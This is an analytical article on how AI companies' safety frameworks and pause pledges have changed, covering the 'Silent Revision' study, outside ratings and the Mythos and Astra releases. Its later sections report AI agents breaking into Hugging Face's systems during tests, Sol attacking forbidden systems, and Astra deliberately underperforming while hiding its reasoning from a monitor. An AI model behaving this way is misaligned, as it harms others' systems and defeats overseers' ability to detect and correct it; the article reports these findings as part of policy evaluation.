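An example with invented numbers shows why reasonable people disagree about unilateral pledges. Suppose a careful developer and one rival each choose whether to pause or continue. Each developer's score measures how good the outcome is for it, counting its profits and its share of any disaster. A developer scores 3 if both pause, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it pauses alone. The careful developer has firmly pledged to pause, so the rival only has to decide whether to join it.

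| Value of continuing alone | Rival gets if it pauses | Rival gets if it continues | Rival's best choice | Careful developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Pause | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Continue | 0 |

If continuing alone is worth 2, the pledge works because the rival would rather pause too, and both developers get the best result available. If continuing alone is worth 4, the rival takes the lead, and the careful developer gets 0 when it could have had 1 by continuing. The Index's reviewers, who want the unilateral pledges back, have the stronger argument in the first case, and Kaplan has the stronger argument in the second.

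The rival also has to believe the pledge. Suppose it thinks the careful developer will pause with probability *p*. If continuing alone is worth 2, the rival's expected value is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from continuing, so it should pause only if *p* is above one half. A pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it likes may therefore fail even with a rival that would prefer to pause. If continuing alone is worth 4, the expected value of continuing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than that of pausing however much the rival trusts the pledge.

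Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Transformer both describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the case where continuing alone is worth 4. Whether that is right probably depends on the rival. When the moderator at Davos told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But he argued that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out. He seems to think that continuing alone could be worth less than 4 between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but 4 between the US and China. If so, a unilateral pledge might persuade some competitors, but one determined rival would be enough to make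 it fail.

Verification could help even when continuing alone is worth 4. The careful developer could promise to pause for as long as it can see that the rival has paused too. If the rival continued openly, the careful developer would also continue, and the rival would get only 1 instead of the 3 it would get by pausing. The rival might still be tempted to cheat in secret. If inspectors would catch it with probability *d*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 as long as *d* is above one third.

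An imperfect inspection system could therefore be enough, but the required chance of detection rises with how much a developer would gain by continuing alone. If continuing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. They would also have to catch them early, because a careful developer that finds out a year later may never catch up. Anthropic thinks the gain would be enormous, since whoever continues in secret could take the lead. It also points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

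Anthropic's current promise to match careful competitors is a conditional pledge of this kind, but without the inspectors. Karnofsky admits it is very hard to know what precautions competitors are taking, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He expects the promise to do little good or harm as it stands.

He also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the illustration, that would be true of any rival for which continuing alone is worth 4. His point makes more sense if he means companies that don't take the danger seriously and would rather race than have everyone stop. Such a company might value a joint pause at only 0.5, less than the 1 it gets when both continue. Even perfect inspection would not persuade it to pause, and it would probably stop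 only if a government made it.

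## Have the frameworks weakened as a whole?

The pause pledges are a few sentences in frameworks that contain dozens of other promises about what a company tests for, who checks the results and what it publishes. A company could drop its pause pledge and strengthen the other promises, or do the reverse, and the Index's grades don't distinguish these cases. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 paper by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, compares whole frameworks with their earlier versions.

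Zhu found that when companies changed an existing promise, they weakened it about three-quarters of the time. That figure is a share of the changes, not of all the promises, and it excludes anything the companies added.

### How Zhu compared the documents

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), along with nine related documents and whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have published only one version, so the comparison covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. These seven companies made 19 numbered or dated revisions. Zhu traced twelve of them line by line, leaving out six smaller Anthropic revisions and Google DeepMind's first revision.

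Zhu compared the versions commitment by commitment, counting as a commitment any statement that the company must, will, aims to or may do something. Plain descriptions such as "we test for this" counted as firm promises. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart in the older one. This produced 710 entries.

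A change counts only if it is material, meaning it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Microsoft, for example, weakened a commitment by promising to discuss how to improve its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. xAI also weakened a commitment in June 2026. It had said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but it replaced this limit with risk criteria that contain no number.

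Two of the rules push the count towards weakening. The first counts mixed changes, such as Meta's "Deploy with mitigations", as weakenings. Even if all 54 mixed changes were counted as strengthenings instead, 58% of the changes would still be weakenings, so the majority doesn't depend on this rule.

Under the other rule, commitments that a company moved to a related document or turned into recommendations also count as weakened, though there are only eight. One is Anthropic's plan for security audits, which moved from its Responsible Scaling Policy to the document it wrote for California's SB 53. The commitment might bind Anthropic more firmly there, but its wording is vaguer. It now mentions regular testing and independent review instead of specifying independent tests by expert attackers.

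### What happened to the promises

The table shows the results for each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Commitments in the older version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
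| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 |

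*Silent Revision* reports as its main result that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, or 75% (95% confidence interval 70% to 80%). The rows add up to 307 changes, which still gives 75%. The extra change comes from Google DeepMind's version 3.0, for which one of Zhu's tables implies 24 changes and another lists 23.

Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, the companies weakened about 43%, strengthened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged. Weakenings therefore made up about three quarters of the material changes. Some commitments are counted more than once because a company revised the same document several times.

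Counting additions changes the result more. If each new commitment counts as an improvement, the companies made 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse. The documents grew, but the promises already in them became looser. It's hard to know how much the additions are worth, because a sentence saying that the company "may" do something counts as a commitment, and some of the additions could be sentences like that.

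Anthropic made 103 of the 230 weakenings. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that weaken a commitment falls from 75% to 67%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one company. Anthropic's February 2026 revision loosened its commitments more thoroughly than any other revision in the collection, leaving only nine of the 69 earlier commitments materially unchanged and strengthening four.

The loosening also started early, more than a year before the Index's reviewers noticed it in 2026. In Anthropic's first revision, in October 2024, 47 of the 57 changes to existing commitments were weakenings. Its models were much less capable then, and the political climate that Karnofsky later cited as a reason for dropping the pause had not yet developed. Some of those early changes may only have corrected a first version that promised too much detail.

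### Meta and Google DeepMind

The Index's reviewers put Meta among the companies that backslid. They may be right about the pause pledge, but across its whole framework Meta strengthened slightly more commitments (13) than it weakened (11). It also added 57, a third of all the additions in the study. Meta's framework weakened overall only if the weakened commitments mattered much more than the rest.

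Google DeepMind weakened 17 commitments and strengthened seven in version 3.0 of its framework. In version 3.1, seven months later, it strengthened ten and weakened six. This didn't necessarily undo the first revision, because the ten strengthened commitments may not be the ones it had weakened earlier. Across both revisions, it weakened commitments 23 times and strengthened them 17 times.

The counts suggest that the criticism of OpenAI is too mild. The Index's case against OpenAI depends mainly on the company's clause about competitors, but that clause is one of 30 weakenings in a revision with only two strengthenings. The share of weakenings, 94%, is about the same as in Anthropic's version 3.0, which attracted far more criticism.

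The four companies that the Index groups together look quite different when the comparison includes their other promises. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened most of what they had written. Google DeepMind loosened its framework and then partly tightened it. Meta wrote a longer framework and strengthened about as many old promises as it weakened.

### What a count can't weigh

Each change adds one to the total, however important it is. The change to Anthropic's promise to pause training until its security was ready is one of the 230 weakenings, and so is Microsoft's switch from a discussion every six months to one every twelve. These changes are not equally important, and a reader who cares mainly about whether companies will stop when a model becomes dangerous could reasonably ignore most of the table.

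Giving more weight to just one of Meta's 11 weakenings could change the balance. If that one mattered three times as much as an ordinary change, the weakenings would add up to 13, the same as the strengthenings. If it mattered ten times as much, the weakenings would be ahead by 20 to 13. Losing a promise to stop development could easily matter that much, but the 57 additions would also need weights, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

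A company's writing style affects the totals too. If a company describes its response to a dangerous model in five sentences and later deletes them all, that counts as five weakenings, while deleting the same promise written in one sentence counts as one. Percentages are therefore safer to compare than totals, but neither measures how much risk a change creates.

Counting also treats promises about today's models and promises about future ones alike. Williams and Freund call version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy the most significant update so far, but stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had in place. This can be consistent with the 56 weakenings because some of the largest losses concern what Anthropic would do about models it had not yet built.

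Zhu considered scoring the changes against an outside standard for a good framework, but rejected this because it would measure a document's quality and miss changes that the standard doesn't cover. That was probably the right choice for a study of whether companies disclose their changes. But it means the count shows the direction of most changes without showing their combined effect on how strong the frameworks are overall.

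### How much the companies disclosed

The title of *Silent Revision* refers to a second result, about what someone would learn from a company's own explanation of a revision without comparing the two texts. Zhu checked each material change, including additions, against the company's changelog, announcement or other account, and put it in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the account makes clear that this commitment, or a recognisable group that includes it, changed in this direction. OpenAI's changelog does this for the clause about competitors.
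- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the subject but leaves out what changed or in which direction. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence", without adding that the discussions would be half as frequent.
- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change at all. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions that it had dropped its promise to keep enabling government access to its models for testing.

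The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. There are two versions, because a vague mention could count either way. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (27 + 31) / 86 = 67%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27 / 86 = 31%. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about the revision but clearly identified only a third of the changes. The changes it missed include the removal of the watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

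Companies published accounts of what they changed in eight of the revisions. Those accounts did not mention 252 of the 392 changes (64%) on the strict reading, or 118 (30%) on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so a rate can't be calculated for it.

| Revision | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings silent (strict) | Strengthenings silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
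| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |

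Of the 252 silent changes, 94 added new commitments and another 28 strengthened existing ones. A company has no obvious reason to conceal either kind, so a silent change is not necessarily an attempt to hide a weakened commitment. Zhu says that "silent" describes the public record, not the company's motive. Some changes probably went unmentioned because the company was summarising a long document.

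The changes that matter most in the Index were among the better announced. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause, OpenAI listed its clause about competitors, and Meta's changelog gives the old and new instructions for high-risk models. The main exceptions are Anthropic's first weakening of its pause commitment, made in 2024 without mention, and Google DeepMind's provision on marginal risk. All 17 weakenings in Google DeepMind's version 3.0 were silent on the strict reading, so the company announced that provision only partly, if at all.

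#### Whether companies hide weakenings

Companies identified their weakenings less often than their strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test treats each change as independent, and changes within one revision aren't, because the same people wrote a single account of them all. The evidence is therefore weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

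Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the rates are 65% for weakenings (107 of 164) and 59% for strengthenings (22 of 37). The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but in Anthropic's version 3.0 it is only two percentage points and depends on four strengthenings.

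On the lenient reading, the difference nearly disappears. Companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their announcements entirely. They were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely than a strengthening, as when Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. This vagueness is a problem for anyone relying on the announcement, though a milder one than concealment.

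Longer accounts were not much better at identifying changes. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 clearly identified just over half of its changes, a larger share than Anthropic identified in 14,000 words. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, but the number of items per change had almost no relationship with the silent rate, and there are only eight revisions to compare.

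A marked-up copy of the text avoids the problem because it shows every edit. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes (four weakenings and one addition), all visible in the marked-up copy. Anthropic's prose summaries fully identified only three of them. On this basis, Zhu proposes that companies be required to list every material change.

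#### Before and after January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks. On the strict reading, the silent rate rose from 60% in the three revisions before that date (92 of 153 changes) to 67% in the five after it (160 of 239), whereas it should have fallen if the law had made companies more open. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, including xAI's revisions.

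Neither difference is strong evidence about the law, because the two groups contain mostly different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The later group also leaves out four revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies in 2026. These would count as fully disclosed, so including them would lower the later rate, though probably not by much because they were small.

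### How far to trust the counts

Language models did most of the checking. A Claude system helped with the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and sampled 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. Claude repeated the whole exercise three times without seeing the earlier answers. At least one of these runs disagreed with the existing labels on 249 entries. For those, Zhu re-examined the texts, had new copies of the model label them again, and settled the remaining disagreements.

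No second person labelled the changes independently. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and made the final decisions. Agreement between several Claude models shows that they apply the rules consistently. But the models could all share a mistake, and an error in the rules would affect every run. Zhu has released the labels and the quoted passages, so other researchers can check them.

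Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged Anthropic's promises, which could have biased the results in the company's favour. There is no obvious sign of this, since Anthropic's version 3.0 had one of the highest shares of weakenings.

The results on whether commitments became weaker or stronger are more reliable than those on whether companies announced the changes. Two other Claude models labelled a sample of fifty entries, and Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.92 for both models on the direction of a change and about 0.6 on whether it was announced. The second figure is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

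The disclosure figures also changed during the checks. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, because many changes first labelled silent turned out to have a vague mention somewhere. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. Either of these is therefore a better single number to quote from the study than the lenient rate.

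It can be hard to decide whether a company announced a change. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure. When it announced version 3.0, it said it was adopting more realistic unilateral commitments but didn't mention this one. Zhu first classified the change as partly announced, then as announced because the general statement was enough, and both classifications are defensible.

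The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting. It is 49% instead of 64% when measured by section of the document, with a section counted as announced if the company clearly identified any change in it. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies are worse at this than, for example, banks revising their risk policies.

### What outside ratings add

Another way to judge whether frameworks have weakened is to score each version against a fixed list of good practices. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the Index borrows, has done this since October 2024. In its first ratings, it gave xAI 0 out of 5, called Meta and Mistral "very weak" and OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and ranked Anthropic first, according to TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

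By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% if the company didn't mention the practice to 100% for exemplary measures, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains. TIME reported the new scores and two of the earlier ones:

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not reported | 35% | Down |
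| OpenAI | Not reported | 33% | Not reported |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | Up |
| Google DeepMind | Not reported | 20% | Down |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | Up |

The companies' scores seem to have converged. Scores fell for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks in 2024, and rose for Meta and xAI, which published their first ones in February 2025. An average across the industry could therefore rise while the strongest frameworks got weaker. But SaferAI made its method more detailed between the two editions, which accounts for some of the differences, so small changes in score don't mean much.

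Anthropic's score fell partly because it had relaxed its rule on insider theft days before releasing its Claude 4 models. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that this was "very bad process". He said Google had done some good safety research but scored low because it made few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings didn't take all of the company's safety work into account, which is true of any rating based mainly on a policy document.

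A later assessment of all twelve developers, which *Silent Revision* describes as the most thorough so far, also used 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. With scores this low, the frameworks had little room to weaken, and most companies could have improved a lot by copying each other.

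As with the Index's grades, a company can score well even after weakening its commitments. OpenAI came second in SaferAI's ratings three months after a revision in which nearly every change to an existing commitment weakened it.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks and Meta a D+. By July 2026, Anthropic had risen to a B- after weakening 56 commitments and strengthening four. Google DeepMind had fallen to a C after a revision that mostly strengthened its framework. Meta had risen to a C-, and OpenAI's grade was unchanged.

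## Does weaker wording mean weaker practice?

A company can protect its models better or worse than its framework requires. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped a promise to keep giving governments access to its models for testing. The UK AI Security Institute still tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra when it acts as an agent. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute would have had more time under the old promise.

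A company can also fail to follow a strict rule, because nobody checks or because it reads an ambiguous phrase in its own favour. Even when a company does what it promised, it may have planned to do it anyway. Evidence about practice therefore has to show what a company did and whether its commitment affected that.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to protect model weights and to report what their models can do. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and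 agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 52%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies that signed earlier generally did better:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 42.5% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |

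The scores that Wang and colleagues list for the first group average 71.4%, so there is probably an error somewhere, but it is much smaller than the gap between the groups. They doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. All 16 companies had signed nearly the same text, so the wording can't explain why their scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

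A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. As with the Index, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. The researchers acknowledge that full disclosure could help attackers, but they think most companies could reveal more, because at least one company had published enough to meet each of the security indicators.

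Some of the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 52% is therefore the share of promises for which the researchers found public evidence or gave credit under their rules, not the share that the companies kept.

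Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company selling a model has a reason to do that anyway. The study also can't show what happens when a company weakens a promise, because it scored each company only once, against a fixed text.

Companies may also be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. New indicators and newly added companies may explain some of the drop. But if companies are publishing less, a repeat of the White House study could find lower scores even if their safety work had not changed.

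### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause training, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that it says build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity.

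Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Neither version 3.0 of the policy nor the version before it had a threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic was stricter than either required.

Anthropic also added a safety check inside the company just as it was removing commitments from its policy. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos widely, it held the model back for a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, which Anthropic says it had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February, the same day Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy. But a day is a short time to examine such a capable model, and Anthropic reports that it found problems in its safety processes after it had begun using Mythos internally.

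#### Who or what restricted it

Anthropic's account of the April decision cites the model's abilities and mentions no government order. The US government became more involved later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project in June, after several weeks of work with the government, the security industry and its partners. That month Anthropic also released a successor to the model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

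After the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Mythos 5 also became unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved. By then, Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use its most capable models.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. That is roughly what Anthropic said it would do, since in April it was already planning safeguards for later public models. But it also means the restriction delayed a public release only briefly.

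Commercial caution could also explain the April decision. If criminals had used Mythos to break into the systems of Anthropic's customers, the company would have lost business and probably faced lawsuits. Anthropic could have limited the release out of concern for the public or for its own reputation, and we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

#### A possible breach of the new policy

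Anthropic had offered more reporting in return for dropping the pause, and it may have broken one of the new reporting rules almost immediately. Under version 3.0, it had to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deploy[ed]" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

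Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April, 42 days after wider internal use of the model began. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably broke the first rule, because some Glasswing partners had used the model for weeks before the announcement. Some commenters disagreed, saying that "public" normally means anyone can get access. But Anthropic's system card cites this rule to explain why the company published the discussion, which suggests that it considered the limited release a public deployment.

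The post's conclusion about the 30-day rule is less certain. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos acting against its developers' wishes to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The policy also didn't say how soon Anthropic had to decide. The deadline is hard to miss because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision, which it can postpone.

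If Anthropic did break a rule, the direct harm was probably small, because the discussion came out only a few weeks late. A breach would still be a bad sign for a policy that now depends so heavily on reporting. It would also mean that, for the same model, Anthropic did more than its policy required about release and less than it required about disclosure.

### OpenAI's pause before Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 are a better test of a framework, because the company says it was following one. They also came after a security breach in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the breach.

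| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold |
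| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public with extra safeguards |

The formal rating could not have triggered either training pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed the breach and the large run restarted four days before the company announced the rating.

#### What the framework required

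OpenAI's framework says the company must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity abilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. But according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. When it rated Astra Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

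OpenAI therefore acted earlier than the strict wording required but did not halt completely. This is consistent with the framework, which also directs the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But it shows a weakness in the rule, because OpenAI decides when to issue the rating and could avoid a formal halt by withholding the rating until the safeguards are ready.

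There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the rating for that reason, and the rating seems fairly cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's own experts watched Astra build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI could have emphasised Irregular's result to justify a lower rating.

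OpenAI's 2023 wording would probably have led to much the same outcome, since it also made further development depend on safeguards. And OpenAI did not announce that it was using its 2025 clause about competitors. Astra is therefore good evidence that OpenAI still takes its thresholds seriously, but it doesn't test the clause critics object to most.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the document now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. OpenAI says it wants broader safeguards, so the new version may well be stricter, but the company is rewriting the rules just as they have started to constrain it.

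#### Framework, breach or government?

The framework best explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August. OpenAI announced them the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and the framework requires safeguards at that level even for models the company uses only internally.

The breach best explains the two-week pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reported, but its September account says it paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The pause is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a written commitment can stop a company. The hold on the large run probably had both causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's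 research.

The government apparently didn't order the delay. A White House official said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI may still have been trying to avoid an order. It had reason to expect trouble if it released Astra too soon, because the Future of Life Institute reports that restrictions similar to those on Fable 5 later applied to Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

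Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests. But in mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which had the firmer written rule, paused, while Anthropic, which had removed its commitment to pause training, did not. That is consistent with wording affecting practice, but two companies are too few to settle the question. The breaches may also have differed in seriousness, and Anthropic may already have had better safeguards.

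The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The company says the new security work caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Those are real sacrifices, but much smaller than stopping for a year while competitors catch up.

#### Better safeguards for a more dangerous model

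OpenAI tightened its practice considerably without changing the wording of its framework. Previously, it did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. In August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

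OpenAI also changed when it tests models. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised it to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees use a model widely "rather than after". Testing afterwards can inform a public release but can't prevent damage already done inside the company. For Astra, OpenAI made passing alignment tests (checks that a model behaves as intended) a condition of internal use, and then limited access for an initial period. This is close to the institute's advice, though OpenAI doesn't say the Index prompted the change.

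Better safeguards don't necessarily reduce risk if the model is also more dangerous. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra is better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI asked both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning detected this nearly every time with Sol but less than 11% of the time with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

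OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the safeguards as a whole to be sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that Astra evaded monitors mostly when researchers told it to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. These findings are reassuring about Astra's normal behavior, but less so about whether OpenAI would notice if Astra behaved differently.

### What outsiders can't see

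OpenAI published a summary of its case that Astra's safeguards were good enough, but not the full internal report its leaders relied on. Anthropic removed passages from its public risk report on Mythos, though it showed them to technical staff and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. Both companies have good reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but outsiders can't fully check either company's judgment without those details.

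Outsiders can see even less of the companies' internal discussions. OpenAI's safety advisers may have asked for a longer pause, or its leaders may have wanted a shorter one. Anthropic may have considered releasing Mythos to everyone and changed its mind after talking to its lawyers. Companies may also have failed to restrict models they should have restricted, and those failures would be less likely to become public than decisions to hold a model back. These cases involve only Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta.

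Some observations would help to separate the explanations:

| If the main cause is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| The framework | The company stops at a threshold it set in advance, even without a recent breach or government pressure, and internal records show staff relying on the rule |
| Government pressure | Delays begin after contact with officials and end when they approve |
| Commercial caution | The company also restricts models that its framework doesn't cover, mostly after incidents or when customers could be harmed, and is less willing to wait when a competitor is about to release |

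The April restriction of Mythos fits the last row best, although a restriction made out of concern for the public would look much the same. The restored access to Mythos 5 fits the second row. The restrictions on Astra partly fit the first row, but the recent breach makes it hard to be sure.

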